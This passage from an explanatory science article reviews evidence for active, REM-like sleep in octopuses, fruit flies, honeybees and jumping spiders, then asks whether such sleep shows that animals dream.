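The researchers showed three of the octopuses a visual stimulus on a monitor and timed their reactions. The octopuses typically took 4 seconds to react when alert, 6 seconds in quiet sleep and 32 seconds in active sleep. The test has a weakness, because an octopus with narrowed pupils and moving eyes might react slowly only because it cannot see the screen well.

A vibration test avoids that problem, but the researchers tried it on only one octopus. They used a hammer that struck with increasing force and ran 20 trials in each state. When alert, the octopus often reacted to the hammer's movement before the blow. In active sleep, it usually responded only to the hardest blow or not at all. The researchers did not test for rebound.

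The researchers also saw octopuses turn dark on one half of the body while the other half stayed pale, usually for about ten seconds. They suggest this could be one-sided sleep, like a dolphin's. But they could not reliably test one eye at a time, and the octopuses may have been reacting to their own reflections in the glass.

In an email to CNN quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, Medeiros and her colleague Sidarta Ribeiro said that active sleep seems analogous to REM sleep, but that nobody can say for certain that octopuses dream "because they cannot tell us that".

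### Testing active sleep itself

The 2023 study of *Octopus laqueus* by Pophale and colleagues was the first of these to test both arousal and rebound in active sleep.

| Study | Animals | Harder to rouse? | Rebound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 5 old and 4 young cuttlefish | Not tested | Yes, in quiet rest (young animals) |
| Iglesias and colleagues | 6 adult cuttlefish | Not tested | Not tested |
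| Medeiros and colleagues | 4 octopuses | Yes (3 animals by sight, 1 by vibration) | Not tested |
| Pophale and colleagues | 5 octopuses for arousal, 6 for rebound | Yes, in both stages | Yes, in active sleep |

On a typical day in water at 22°C, an octopus had about ten bouts of active sleep. They lasted 75 seconds on average, with about 50 minutes of quiet sleep between them. The bouts were most frequent during the animal's usual daytime, and this daily rhythm continued through three days of constant light or constant darkness, so an internal clock probably controls it. In warmer water, the time between bouts was shorter by about five minutes for each extra degree.

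In the arousal test, weak taps that made awake octopuses move had no effect in either stage of sleep, and stronger taps often stopped the changes in skin pattern.

After the two days without daytime sleep, the octopuses had more frequent bouts of active sleep on both of the following nights. When the researchers interrupted bouts in three animals by brushing them, the next bout came about 22 minutes sooner than it did after an uninterrupted one. This looks like a specific need for active sleep, but the brushing itself could have changed the timing. Brushing the octopuses during quiet sleep would show whether it did.

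Pophale said the rebound "nails down the active stage as being an essential stage of sleep" in *Octopus sleep is surprisingly similar to humans and contains a wake-like stage*, a statement from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, where the group works. Rebound is good evidence that the octopus regulates its active sleep, but showing that active sleep is essential would require evidence that octopuses do worse without it, which the study did not look for.

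### Recording from an octopus's brain

An octopus can reach almost any part of its own body and pull off anything attached to it. To prevent this, the researchers anaesthetised nine octopuses and cut two to four centimetres off the tips of their arms. At least two days later, they glued a plastic ring to the cartilage around the brain. The next day, they opened a small hole in the cartilage, fixed the animal's head to a metal rod and lowered a thin probe with many recording sites into its brain. Afterwards, they killed the octopuses, made the brains transparent and used a microscope to find where each probe had been.

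The octopuses slept in this apparatus, though their first active sleep came, on average, about 13 hours after recording began. Bouts of active sleep were about as long and as frequent as in freely moving animals. The researchers noticed some differences in the skin changes, but could not tell whether the restrained animals slept less deeply or the cameras captured less of the body.

The local field potential was much stronger in active sleep than in quiet sleep. The strongest activity came from the superior frontal and vertical lobes, two connected regions that octopuses use for learning and memory. In both lobes, activity was stronger in active sleep than in waking. The superior frontal lobe produced rhythms at about 30 Hz, and the vertical lobe produced large, slow waves.

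The description "wake-like" depends partly on a comparison across all the recording sites. Sites with strong activity in waking also tended to have strong activity in active sleep. The correlation was 0.74 for slow activity (0.1–10 Hz) and 0.95 for fast activity (20–150 Hz), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because some sites may pick up strong signals in any state, for example because of the surrounding tissue. The correlations with waking were even higher for the brief flashes of colour that interrupt quiet sleep, at 0.94 for slow activity and 0.99 for fast activity. The researchers cannot say whether those flashes are part of quiet sleep, a separate stage or moments of waking.

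The study's waking data also came only from the first minute after each awakening, when the octopus was still fixed by the head, so the study did not compare active sleep with hunting, hiding or exploring. The evidence shows that the octopus brain is strongly active during active sleep, in many of the regions that are active in waking, but not that it is doing the same things.

During quiet sleep, the brain was nearly silent between the colour flashes except for bursts at 12–18 Hz that lasted up to a second. The researchers detected 18,058 bursts in three animals, mostly without any visible change in behaviour. The bursts resemble the sleep spindles of human N2 sleep, which may help to consolidate memories, in frequency and duration. They also occurred in regions linked with learning. But similar rhythms can come from very different circuits, and the octopuses did not have the slow waves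 that spread across large areas of the mammalian brain in deep sleep.

### Turning skin patterns into numbers

The researchers needed a way to measure how alike the skin patterns in sleep and waking were. They filmed 98 bouts of active sleep in three octopuses from above, at very high resolution. In each frame, a program found the mantle, the sac-like body behind the head, and rotated the image so that the mantle always faced the same way. The researchers then gave the image to a neural network already trained to recognise objects in photographs, and took 512 numbers from one of its internal layers. Together these numbers describe the texture of the image.

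Each frame then becomes a point in a space with 512 dimensions, and two patterns that look alike should lie close together. If *a* and *b* are two frames, the distance between them is

√[(a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₅₁₂ − b₅₁₂)²].

If only two numbers described the skin pattern in each frame, for example, the patterns (2, 1) and (5, 5) would be √(9 + 16) = 5 units apart. A bout of active sleep traces a path through this space, beginning and ending at the plain white of quiet sleep. The patterns varied in roughly 60 independent ways, so the skin did much more than switch between light and dark.

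The researchers first compared the order of the patterns. At the same moment after the start, the patterns in two bouts differed about six times more than those at neighbouring moments within a single bout. Stretching or compressing the bouts did not make them match, so the octopuses were not running through one fixed sequence at different speeds. However, when the researchers ignored timing and looked for the closest match anywhere in another bout, they often found patterns about as similar as those at neighbouring moments in the same bout. The octopuses seem to repeat a set of patterns across bouts in a varying order, and the set is much the same from one octopus to another.

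Awake octopuses in the laboratory occasionally lay flat and showed a pattern in full, and these patterns fell within the range of those in active sleep. In five animals, the researchers also paired similar waking and sleeping images, marked corresponding points by hand, and warped the waking image to fit the sleeping one. The details of the patterns lined up closely.

This is convincing evidence that some sleeping patterns closely match waking ones, but it does not show how many do, because the researchers chose the pairs for their similarity. The wider comparison shows that the waking patterns they filmed have close counterparts in sleep, but many sleeping patterns might still have no counterpart in waking. That may be why the octopus findings seem to contradict the cuttlefish study, in which most sleeping patterns were unlike waking ones.

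Researchers also cannot tell what caused a skin pattern during sleep just because it matches a waking one. An awake octopus darkens because a predator approaches or the background changes. In sleep, the same signals to the skin could start later in the pathway that controls it, without anything in the brain that represents a predator. Pophale and colleagues say their results are consistent with near-random activation of the high-level circuits that control the skin. If each circuit produces a recognisable piece of pattern, activating the circuits at random would also produce recognisable patterns.

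### Why the skin changes

OIST's statement gives three possible explanations for the skin patterns. The octopus may be maintaining its pigment cells. It may be practising its patterns to improve its camouflage when awake. Or it may be reliving events such as a hunt or an escape, with its skin showing the pattern that went with each one, which would be something like dreaming. Sam Reiter, the senior researcher, describes the skin as a "visual readout" of the sleeping brain, but says the group does not know which explanation, if any, is correct.

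These explanations have parallels in other animals. The twitches of newborn rats may help to calibrate the body, and sleeping zebra finches activate the muscles for fragments of their song. Reliving an event would be closer to replay in rats, in which place cells fire again in the order they fired during a particular journey.

The published data do not favour the idea that octopuses relive events during active sleep. If they did, a replayed hunt should have a recognisable order, and each animal's skin patterns should reflect its own history. The researchers found no fixed order, and different animals showed a similar set of patterns. But the study was not designed to detect reliving, since nobody recorded what the octopuses had done beforehand or gave them different experiences.

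Pophale and colleagues say that researchers need to find out whether they can change the skin patterns octopuses show during active sleep. They could keep one group of octopuses on black-and-white gravel for a week and another on plain sand. If active sleep only maintains the pigment cells, both groups should show the same range of patterns. If the octopuses are practising their camouflage or reliving waking experiences, the gravel group should show more of the mottled pattern that hides an octopus on gravel.

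Telling practising from reliving would require another experiment. Researchers could expose an awake octopus to an unusual series of events, such as a looming shadow that provokes a threat display, then a crab to hunt, then a new place to hide. If the octopus relives the events in active sleep, the skin patterns it showed during them should recur in the same order more often than chance predicts, ideally along with the brain activity recorded at the time. If it is practising, the order should not matter, but preventing active sleep should make it worse at matching a new background. Even clear evidence that the brain replays the events would not show whether the octopus experiences the replay.

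The colour changes could also be a side effect of activity that has some other function. Iglesias's group points out that a conspicuous cuttlefish risks attracting predators, so one might expect evolution to have suppressed the changes if they were useless. But the risk may be small for *Octopus laqueus* because it normally sleeps hidden in its den.

### The octopus called Costello

In November 2026 the Swedish magazine Forskning & Framsteg opened its article *Drömmer bläckfiskar som människor?* ("Do octopuses dream like people?") with an octopus that suddenly wakes, changes colour, waves its arms and squirts ink, and asked whether the animal had had a nightmare. The description closely matches a case that Eric Ramos and colleagues reported in a 2023 preprint, *Abnormal behavioral episodes associated with sleep and quiescence in Octopus insularis*.

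Costello, a male octopus, lived in a laboratory at the Rockefeller University in New York. According to National Geographic's *Do octopuses dream?*, researchers noticed that the water in his tank was murky and checked the video from earlier that day. It showed him coming out of sleep, making defensive movements and releasing ink. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers searched 3,600 hours of footage and found three similar episodes. Costello released ink in two of the four. The longest resembled an octopus's response to an attack, though there was no predator in the tank.

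The preprint suggests that Costello may have been reacting to a bad memory, or may have had something like a human parasomnia, a sleep disorder such as sleepwalking or night terrors. According to ScienceAlert, the researchers thought he might have been remembering an earlier attack, since attacks can leave an animal's nervous system oversensitive for a long time.

Robyn Crook, a neurobiologist at San Francisco State University who was not involved in the research, offered simpler explanations for Costello's episodes in Live Science's *Watch an octopus waking up from what scientists think could have been a nightmare*. Something may have startled him, or he may have been losing control of his arms through senescence, the decline octopuses go through shortly before they die. Crook's group had found that senescence is associated with nervous system damage in another species, the giant Pacific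 octopus. Costello died shortly after the episodes, and Ramos told Live Science that he could not rule out senescence as a cause.

National Geographic reports that the researchers did not see Costello repeat these actions, such as the wild thrashing, during the day. This counts against a general loss of control, which should appear at any time. But old age might also disturb sleep itself or confuse an octopus as it wakes, and the researchers cannot separate these possibilities with one dying animal.

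Another problem with the nightmare interpretation is that Costello was coming out of sleep when he thrashed and inked. He may already have been awake and frightened, in which case his movements would not show what had happened in his brain beforehand. People who wake abruptly from deep sleep can also look terrified and remember nothing.

Recording from the brain during such an episode would be difficult. Marcelo Magnasco, a co-author of the preprint, asked New Scientist, "Where do you put electrodes on an animal that has no shape?" Pophale's group published one method the following month, but it involved fixing the octopus's head and shortening its arms, so the animal could not have thrashed around its tank as Costello did. Filming several octopuses round the clock, from maturity until death, would be more practical. Ramos notes that few laboratories do this and that many kill their octopuses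 before old age sets in, so researchers may have missed similar episodes. If the episodes occurred only in the last weeks of life, senescence would be the most likely cause. If healthy young octopuses had them too, especially just after active sleep, researchers would have better reason to suspect that something in that sleep triggered them.

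## Active sleep in flies, bees and spiders

In octopuses, active sleep combines movement with strong brain activity. In jumping spiders the term refers only to movement, and in fruit flies it refers to a stage in which the fly is still but its brain activity resembles that of an awake fly. Flies also make small rhythmic movements while asleep, but mostly when their brains are less active.

### The five-minute rule

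In most studies of fly sleep, researchers put each fly in a narrow tube crossed by an infrared beam and count how often the fly breaks the beam. They score five minutes without a beam break as sleep, because flies that have kept still for that long are harder to rouse (Van De Poll and van Swinderen, 2021, *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*). For about two decades, nearly everyone who used this rule treated fly sleep as a single state.

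Closer tests of arousal cast doubt on that. *Current Evidence for Sleep States in Drosophila* (Colt and Harbison, 2026) reviews an experiment that tested flies after different periods of stillness. They were hardest to rouse after five to ten minutes, easier after about 20, and harder again at around 30. After 45 to 60 minutes, they responded as readily as flies that had been still for less than five. Flies therefore seem to move between deeper and lighter sleep, but researchers had to record brain activity to find out whether it was wake-like.

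### A rhythm at both ends of sleep

In *Oscillatory brain activity in spontaneous and induced sleep stages in flies*, Yap, Grabowska and colleagues (2017) tethered flies above a ball floating on air, so the flies could walk, stand or sleep. The researchers put a fine glass electrode into each side of the fly's brain and recorded the local field potential day and night.

In the ten flies analysed, brain activity was lower overall in sleep than in waking, but a rhythm at 7–10 Hz came and went during sleep. It was strongest in the first two minutes of a sleep bout and just before the fly woke. Flies with a strong rhythm were no easier to rouse than those with a weak one, so the rhythm was probably not just a sign of light sleep.

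This is evidence that fly sleep has at least two stages, but it is weak evidence that one of them is wake-like, because the rhythm was mostly absent when the flies were awake, even when they were standing still. The same problem applies to the Argentine tegu's 15 Hz rhythm.

### Thousands of neurons at once

The case for a wake-like stage comes from a different method, calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up and which Leung also used in zebrafish. In *A Paradoxical Kind of Sleep in Drosophila melanogaster*, Tainton-Heap, Kirszenblat and colleagues (2021) used it to follow thousands of neurons in a block of the central brain while the fly fell asleep on its ball.

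The flies' brains stayed about as active as in waking well into the first five minutes of stillness, and then activity fell. Sometimes it rose again to waking levels while the fly remained still. Van Swinderen, who led this research, and Van De Poll add that the active and quiet periods involved largely different groups of cells. If so, the two stages differ in more than the amount of brain activity.

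Most of the wake-like activity occurred during a fly's first five minutes of stillness, before it would usually be counted as asleep. In one experiment that Colt and Harbison describe, flies became gradually less responsive between the first and fifth minutes and then levelled off. The wake-like stage might therefore be a fly falling asleep, more like N1 in people than like REM sleep, which normally follows NREM sleep. The later returns to wake-like activity are better evidence of a separate stage, though they could also be brief awakenings in which the fly doesn't move.

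A resemblance to N1 would weaken the comparison with REM sleep, which is the usual reason for asking whether flies dream. But the stage would be no less relevant to that question, because people woken from N1 report experiences at least as often as people woken from REM sleep.

Electrical recordings also cast some doubt on the term "wake-like". In *Multivariate classification of multichannel long-term electrophysiology data identifies different sleep stages* (2024), Jagannathan, Jeans and colleagues recorded from 16 flies using a probe with 16 recording sites, inserted through the left eye into the centre of the brain. Activity between 5 and 40 Hz was lower in sleep than in waking along the whole probe, and the first two minutes of sleep already differed from waking.

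The researchers then trained a program to tell waking from the middle of a sleep bout, and tested it on stretches of recording not used in training. The program put the probability of being awake at about 0.7 for waking recordings, about 0.3 for the first two minutes of sleep, and close to zero for the middle of sleep. Early sleep therefore fell between waking and mid-bout sleep, which the researchers acknowledge could mean either a distinct stage or a gradual descent into deeper sleep.

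Early sleep resembles waking in calcium imaging but only partly in the local field potential. Calcium imaging shows how many individual cells are active, while the local field potential depends heavily on whether neighbouring cells are active together. A fly's brain in early sleep could therefore have as many cells firing as in waking, but with less coordination among them.

### Putting flies to sleep with light or a drug

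Researchers can also make a fly sleep by activating certain neurons connected to the dorsal fan-shaped body, a structure near the middle of the brain. Yap's group did this in flies with a heat-sensitive channel in these cells. When the group warmed the brain above 29°C, the flies soon fell asleep, and rhythms in the central brain grew stronger. Flies without the channel stayed awake.

Tainton-Heap and colleagues activated cells of this kind with light. The flies stopped responding to mechanical stimuli, but their brains stayed as active as in waking while the light was on. Neurons in the central brain that normally respond to conspicuous sights stopped responding to them. Longer activation also reversed the visual attention problems that flies develop after losing sleep. This is a good reason to call the state sleep, because paralysis alone would be unlikely to do this.

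Anthoney, Tainton-Heap and colleagues (2023), in *Experimentally induced active and quiet sleep engage non-overlapping transcriptional programs in Drosophila*, compared this sleep with sleep caused by gaboxadol, a drug developed to treat insomnia, in the same strain of fly. By the five-minute rule, the two treatments increased sleep by almost the same amount, so timing the flies' stillness would not have shown that they were in different kinds of sleep.

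Light left the average level of brain activity unchanged, whereas the drug reduced it within five minutes and weakened the links between the neurons that remained active. The drug mostly turned down genes involved in metabolism, while light turned up many genes that matter for normal waking functions. According to Colt and Harbison, these include genes that help nerve fibres find their targets and help synapses recycle the packets that hold their chemical messengers.

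These gene results fit the idea that active and quiet sleep have different functions. However, the drug acts throughout the brain and the light forces particular cells to fire, so each may change gene activity in ways unrelated to sleep.

It is also doubtful how closely light-induced sleep resembles natural sleep in flies. Jagannathan's group analysed recordings and found that activity in the central brain was higher than in waking when flies were put to sleep with heat, but lower than in waking during natural sleep. Artificially induced sleep shows that a fly can be unresponsive while its brain is highly active, but not how much of a normal night it spends in that state.

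Anthoney and colleagues mention that isoflurane, a general anaesthetic, makes flies unresponsive without quietening their brains, although it reduces the connections between neurons and the variety of their activity. People under a general anaesthetic usually experience nothing. If the same is true of flies, the overall level of activity in a fly's brain is a poor guide to whether the fly is experiencing anything, including a dream.

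### Mouthparts that move in deep sleep

Evidence suggests that sleeping flies move more when their brains look less awake, whereas in mammals twitching and a wake-like cortex usually occur together. Even with no food present, a sleeping fly occasionally pushes out its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with, and pulls it back in, often several times in a row.

In *A deep sleep stage in Drosophila with a functional role in waste clearance* (2021), van Alphen, Semenza and colleagues filmed tethered flies and found that these movements marked a distinct sleep stage. Flies in this stage were much harder to rouse, and their brains were less active. When the researchers prevented the movements, the flies cleared waste less well and were more likely to die after an injury. The movements therefore seem useful in themselves, perhaps because they help move fluid through the body.

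Jagannathan's group found the same timing. Regular series of mouthpart movements and regular movements of the antennae were both more likely in the middle of a sleep bout than in its first or last two minutes. Sleep in those first and last minutes was closest to waking in the program's analysis, and it was also when Yap's group found the strongest 7–10 Hz rhythm.

Flies also extend their mouthparts when they are awake. On video, the waking and sleeping movements looked alike and repeated at the same pace, but the accompanying brain activity differed. An observer therefore could not tell which state a fly's brain was in from its mouthpart movements alone.

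Anthoney and colleagues note that flies put to sleep with light, whose brains stay wake-like, are sometimes twitchy, so movement and an active brain can occur together. But the movements that researchers have studied most carefully in natural sleep come mainly from the deep stage.

### Two stages or four?

Colt and Harbison conclude that flies have between two and four sleep states, and that researchers have not agreed on how to define them. This is partly because laboratories divide sleep by different measures, including how hard the fly is to rouse, how its mouthparts move, its metabolic rate and its brain activity, and the boundaries fall in different places. In one study, metabolic rate dropped significantly only after 35 minutes of sleep, long after the brain had become less active.

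The higher counts of sleep stages in flies look too high. One comes from Jagannathan's group, which compared four periods called presleep, early sleep, mid-sleep and late sleep. Presleep is the two minutes before the fly stops moving, so the fly is still awake. The group also set the other boundaries by time, counting the first and last two minutes of each bout as early and late sleep. Their program could tell the periods apart, but that does not make each one a stage like N2 or REM sleep. Another study sorted flies' activity into four states, but two of them were kinds of waking.

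There is good evidence for two stages of sleep, a lighter one near the start and a deeper one later. The evidence that the lighter stage is wake-like is narrower, because the studies by Yap, Tainton-Heap, Anthoney and Jagannathan all come from van Swinderen's laboratory at the University of Queensland. An independent group would need to replicate the finding before it could be considered secure.

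*Long-term multichannel recordings in Drosophila flies reveal altered predictive processing during sleep* (2025), which used Jagannathan's recording method, reports that a fly's brain responds less strongly to an unexpected visual stimulus when the fly is asleep. The researchers divided sleep bouts into five parts but could not attribute the weaker response to any one of them. If early sleep resembled waking in this respect, its response should have differed from the others.

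### Honeybees and their antennae

Honeybees sleep in the hive, where researchers can film them. Walter Kaiser described their sleeping posture in the 1980s, and Sauer, Kaiser and colleagues later followed the movements of their antennae through whole bouts of sleep. Van De Poll and van Swinderen report that soon after a bee falls asleep, its antennae move in regular circles. The movement fades towards the middle of the bout. By then the bee's body has sunk closer to the surface, its antennae droop and its jaws rest on the ground.

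Later work confirmed that bees have lighter and deeper sleep stages with different small movements. Moving antennae are a sign of lighter sleep and still ones a sign of deep sleep. In flies, regular antennal movements were most common in the middle of a sleep bout, which is usually the deeper part. Antennal movement therefore seems to indicate lighter sleep in bees but deeper sleep in flies, although the movements may not be of the same kind.

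Deep sleep seems to matter for memory in bees. In 2015 Hanna Zwaka and colleagues trained bees in the presence of an odour and released it again while they slept. Bees that smelled it during deep sleep, when their antennae were still, remembered the task better the next day. Smelling the odour again while awake did not help, nor did smelling a new odour during sleep.

People show a similar effect when researchers expose them during slow-wave sleep to an odour that was present while they were learning. The usual explanation is that the odour prompts the sleeping brain to process the memory again. The same may have happened in the bees, but nobody recorded replay in their brains, and the experiment does not show whether a sleeping bee experiences the odour or anything it recalls.

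Researchers have not shown that bees have a wake-like stage of sleep. Van De Poll and van Swinderen say the evidence for sleep stages in bees is behavioural, and that without brain recordings nobody can tell whether the period of moving antennae is active sleep as they define it in flies. An older study did record from sleeping bees and found that neurons became less responsive. That doesn't settle the question, because a brain can be unresponsive to the outside world and still be active, as in the flies under red light.

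Brain recordings from crayfish, another arthropod, are hard to interpret. Sleeping crayfish, which often lie on their sides, produce rhythms at 15–30 Hz in the central brain. Van De Poll and van Swinderen are reluctant to call this activity wake-like, because slow waves in sleeping mammals are also rhythmic but have little in common with waking.

### Retinas that move at night

In 2020 Daniela Rößler was keeping a few jumping spiders in clear boxes on a windowsill at home. One evening each was hanging motionless, upside down, from a silk thread, as Charles (2026) recounts in *Australian jumping spiders twitch through REM-like sleep*. When Rößler filmed them at night, they also had bouts of twitching.

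Jumping spiders are unusual among arthropods because they can move their retinas. Each of the two main eyes has a long tube behind its lens, with the retina at the end, and muscles swing the tube to point the spider's gaze. Dark skin hides the tubes in adults, but newly emerged spiderlings are translucent, so a camera can record the tubes moving.

In *Regularly occurring bouts of retinal movements suggest an REM sleep–like state*, Rößler, Kim and colleagues (2022) filmed 34 *Evarcha arcuata* spiderlings under infrared light between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. The spiderlings' retinas moved in bouts that typically lasted 77 seconds and came about every 17 minutes. As the night went on, the bouts became 11% longer and the gaps between them 38% longer. Human REM periods also lengthen through the night.

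The spiderlings' bodies also moved during the bouts of retinal movement. Sometimes a single leg or the abdomen twitched, and sometimes all the legs curled in towards the body. The retinas moved during all 135 leg curls, but only about 40% of the 342 retinal bouts included a leg curl. The retinas did not move when the spiders stretched, cleaned themselves or adjusted their thread. These actions need coordination, which suggests that the spiders were awake. Cleaning often came just after a bout, as if the spider had woken briefly.

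Three adults had similar leg curls at intervals of about 28 minutes. The researchers also filmed standing adults from the front and saw rapid retinal movements during partial leg curls, so the two probably remain linked beyond the first days of life.

The study could not establish whether the spiders were asleep, because nobody had tested whether they were harder to rouse or made up for lost sleep. In the news report *Do spiders sleep?*, the sleep researcher Jerry Siegel said that animals may well be active in quiet states, but he found it "hard to imagine" that this was the same thing as REM sleep. National Geographic wrote that the REM-like periods "do imply the animals are having visual dreams", but retinal movements do not imply dreaming in an animal that had not been shown to be asleep.

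Like rapid eye movements in mammals, the retinal movements may be no more than muscle twitches. Rößler's group suggests a way to test whether they reflect what the spider has seen. Researchers can control everything a young jumping spider looks at, so they could show it the same moving pattern every day, record how its retinas follow the pattern, and look for the same movements at night.

In Discover's *Spiders Do Sleep*, Rößler describes a similar test with eye and limb movements during a task. Rößler concedes that even a positive result would not show that spiders dream, just as replay does not show that rats dream.

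### A night with 25 flies

Rößler and Nadja Geiger, both now at the University of Bonn, began to fill the gap with other species, starting with the garden spider *Araneus diadematus*. In Scientific American's *Do Spiders Dream Like Humans Do?*, Rößler explains that the team played these spiders a sound at the wingbeat frequency of wasps and bees, which reliably triggers a defensive display. At night, motionless spiders reacted only to a much stronger stimulus. In *A state with increased arousal threshold in Araneus diadematus*, Rößler and Herberstein present this as new evidence that spiders sleep. Garden spiders also curl their legs, but at the time of the interview the team had not yet shown that they were less responsive during the curling itself.

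In a paper published in October 2026, Geiger, Rößler and colleagues studied *Portia fimbriata*, an Australian jumping spider that hunts other spiders. The spiders were less active at night, and this rhythm persisted without the usual changes in light. A long quiet stage alternated with REM-like bouts, which lasted about 83 seconds and occurred around 11 times a night. During these bouts, the spider's retinas, mouthparts, legs, abdomen and spinnerets (the organs that produce silk) moved.

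According to Charles, awake spiders reacted to a loud sound in about 1.7 seconds, resting spiders in 2.7 seconds and spiders in a REM-like bout in 4.3 seconds. In four of the ten tests during REM-like bouts, the spider did not react. There were few tests, but the result makes it unlikely that the twitching spiders had woken up.

The researchers put 25 live fruit flies into each enclosure for a night to disturb the spiders' sleep. The 13 spiders with usable data slept for 14.8 hours over the following 24 hours, compared with 13.6 hours before the disturbance. Their REM-like time rose by about 80%, from 9.4 to 16.9 minutes, because they had more bouts, not longer ones.

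Time in REM-like sleep increased by a much larger proportion than total sleep. If it had increased by the same proportion, it would have risen to about 10.2 minutes. It increased in 11 of the 13 spiders. If the flies had no effect and each spider was equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, 11 or more would show an increase about 1% of the time. The increase is therefore probably real, and it suggests that the spider regulates this stage separately from the rest of its sleep, as the octopus seems to.

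The size of the rebound is less certain. Eleven bouts of 83 seconds come to about 15 minutes, well above the 9.4 minutes the spiders had before the disturbance and not far below the 16.9 minutes they had after it. The figures may come from different recordings or ways of counting, but the spiders may also have begun the experiment with less REM-like sleep than usual, in which case some of the "rebound" would be a return to normal.

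The flies may also have affected the spiders in ways other than keeping them awake, because a night with 25 flies is stressful, tiring and visually stimulating for a hunting animal. Releasing the flies for the same number of hours by day, and leaving the spiders alone at night, would show whether the extra REM-like sleep depends on lost sleep or on the flies themselves. About 43 of the extra 70 minutes of sleep came during the day, when jumping spiders often stand still while awake, so that part of the increase is less certain. Most of the extra REM-like sleep, about six of the 7.5 minutes, came the next night, when the signs of sleep are clearer.

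*First Evidence of Sleep Rebound Discovered in an Invertebrate* (Starr, 2026) describes the experiment clearly, but its headline is wrong. Researchers had found sleep rebound in fruit flies by 2000, and later in jellyfish, cuttlefish and octopuses. The new finding is a rebound in a spider, and in its REM-like stage in particular.

### When twitching and brain activity come apart

Nobody has yet reported what a spider's brain does during its REM-like bouts. The table compares the stages in the three kinds of animal.

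| Stage | Movement | Brain activity | Response to disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly, first minutes of sleep | Few regular mouthpart or antennal movements | Wake-like in calcium imaging; between waking and deep sleep in electrical recordings | Falling |
| Fruit fly, deep sleep | Repeated mouthpart movements | Reduced | Very weak |
| Fruit fly, sleep caused by light | Still, with occasional twitches | Wake-like | None to mechanical stimuli |
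| Honeybee, early sleep | Antennae move in circles | Not known | Reduced |
| Honeybee, deep sleep | Still, with drooping antennae | Not known | Weaker than in early sleep |
| *Portia*, quiet stage | Still | Not known | Slow |
| *Portia*, REM-like bouts | Retinas, legs and other parts move | Not known | Slowest, sometimes absent |

In *Portia*'s REM-like bouts, as in deep sleep in flies, the animal moves and is hardest to rouse. Deep sleep is the stage in which the fly's brain is less active. If spiders are like flies, their brains might be less active during the twitching than in the still periods around it. If they are like octopuses, which also move and are hard to rouse, their brains would be strongly active during the twitching. Behaviour alone cannot show which is the case. Flies are more closely related to spiders than octopuses are, but that is a weak reason to favour the first possibility,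 given how much bees and flies appear to differ.

Geiger and Rößler told Starr that REM-like or active sleep "may have very deep evolutionary roots", citing spiders, cephalopods and vertebrates. The strength of this comparison depends on which sign of active sleep the animals share. Twitching can accompany a quiet brain in flies, and wake-like brain activity has not yet been shown in sleeping spiders. Rößler's 2022 paper leaned towards convergent evolution, at least for eye movements, which it suggested might be a special feature of animals that rely on vision.

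A web-building spider with poor eyesight might instead move the muscles it uses to sense vibrations, and an insect might move its antennae. On this view, each animal's twitches would reflect the sense it depends on most. This idea makes REM-like sleep hard to rule out, because almost any small movement in a resting animal could count as a sign of it. Mouthpart movements in flies, for example, look like a sign of REM-like sleep but are part of deep sleep.

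Recording from a spider's brain through a whole night would settle whether its REM-like bouts are active sleep in both senses. In 2022 National Geographic reported that Alex Winsor, a neuroethologist, was developing a way to record from the brains of jumping spiders. The electrodes would have to record for hours while the spider slept normally, and leave its retinas and legs free to move.

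## Does active sleep show that an animal dreams?

Suppose that somebody records from a jumping spider's brain all night and finds strong, wake-like activity whenever its legs curl and its retinas move. The spider would then have active sleep in both senses, as the octopus does. Anyone who concluded from this that the spider dreams would be relying on four premises:

1. People in REM sleep usually dream.
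2. This animal has a sleep state similar to REM sleep.
3. The similarity covers whatever produces dreams in people.
4. The animal can have experiences at all.

If all four are true, the animal probably dreams during active sleep. Researchers have good evidence that people dream in REM sleep and, for some species, that active sleep is similar to it. They know much less about what produces dreams, and they could learn almost nothing from recordings of a sleeping spider about whether spiders can have experiences.

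### How far the likeness to human REM sleep goes

The premise about people holds up well if a dream is any experience during sleep, since 81% of REM awakenings in the DREAM archive produced a report with content. The philosopher Nick Everitt objects in a sceptical 2023 book review, *When Animals Dream by David M. Pena-Guzman*, that rapid eye movements correlate only with dream reports, and that people can be wrong about whether they dreamed. Lucid dreamers can send signals while asleep, which largely answers this objection. His other objection is stronger, because dreams do occur without REM sleep and REM sleep does occur without dreams. Finding REM sleep in another species is therefore only weak evidence that it dreams.

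The evidence for a similar state is strong in cats, rats and pigeons, fairly strong in octopuses, and doubtful in bearded dragons. The sleep researcher Jerome Siegel told Knowable Magazine that scientists may expect every animal to have two sleep states and label one of them REM sleep. His criticism is somewhat convincing for zebrafish, in which two laboratories found two quite different "REM-like" states. It is less convincing for octopuses, because they make up for lost active sleep, which would be unexpected if the label were arbitrary.

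The premise that the similarity includes whatever produces dreams is hard to test, because nobody is sure what produces them in people. One candidate is a reduction in slow waves at the back of the cortex. Domhoff (2023) points to parts of the default network, linked brain regions that support imagination and mind-wandering when people are awake. An octopus has neither a cortex nor a default network, though other circuits could have the same function.

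Pigeons look like a better case. *The new science of sleep*, a 2024 review, describes their brain activity in REM sleep as strikingly similar to the pattern associated with dreaming in people, but says this does not prove that pigeons dream. The scans compared REM with NREM sleep rather than dreaming with dreamless sleep. The review also suggests that researchers may soon reconstruct images from a sleeping pigeon's brain activity. These images would show what the bird's visual system was processing, but not whether the bird experienced seeing them.

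### A ceiling on the probability

The premise that the animal can have experiences limits everything else. Suppose someone puts the chance that a species has any experience at 0.3. Suppose also that a conscious sleeper dreams 80% of the time in active sleep and 55% of the time in quiet sleep. The chance that the animal is dreaming at a given moment is then

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in active sleep, and 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.165 in quiet sleep.

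These inputs are illustrative. The 80% and 55% are rounded from data on human awakenings from REM and N2 sleep, and nobody has measured either figure in another animal. The 0.3 is not an estimate for any particular species.

| Chance that the species has any experience | Chance of dreaming in active sleep | Chance of dreaming in quiet sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.055 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.165 |
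| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

The chance that a species dreams cannot exceed the first number in its row. For the species in the second row, that chance would be 0.3 even if active sleep always brought a dream to any animal capable of one. Learning that its sleep is active raises the chance that it dreams by 0.075. Learning something that doubled the chance that it is conscious would raise the active-sleep figure by 0.24, more than three times as much.

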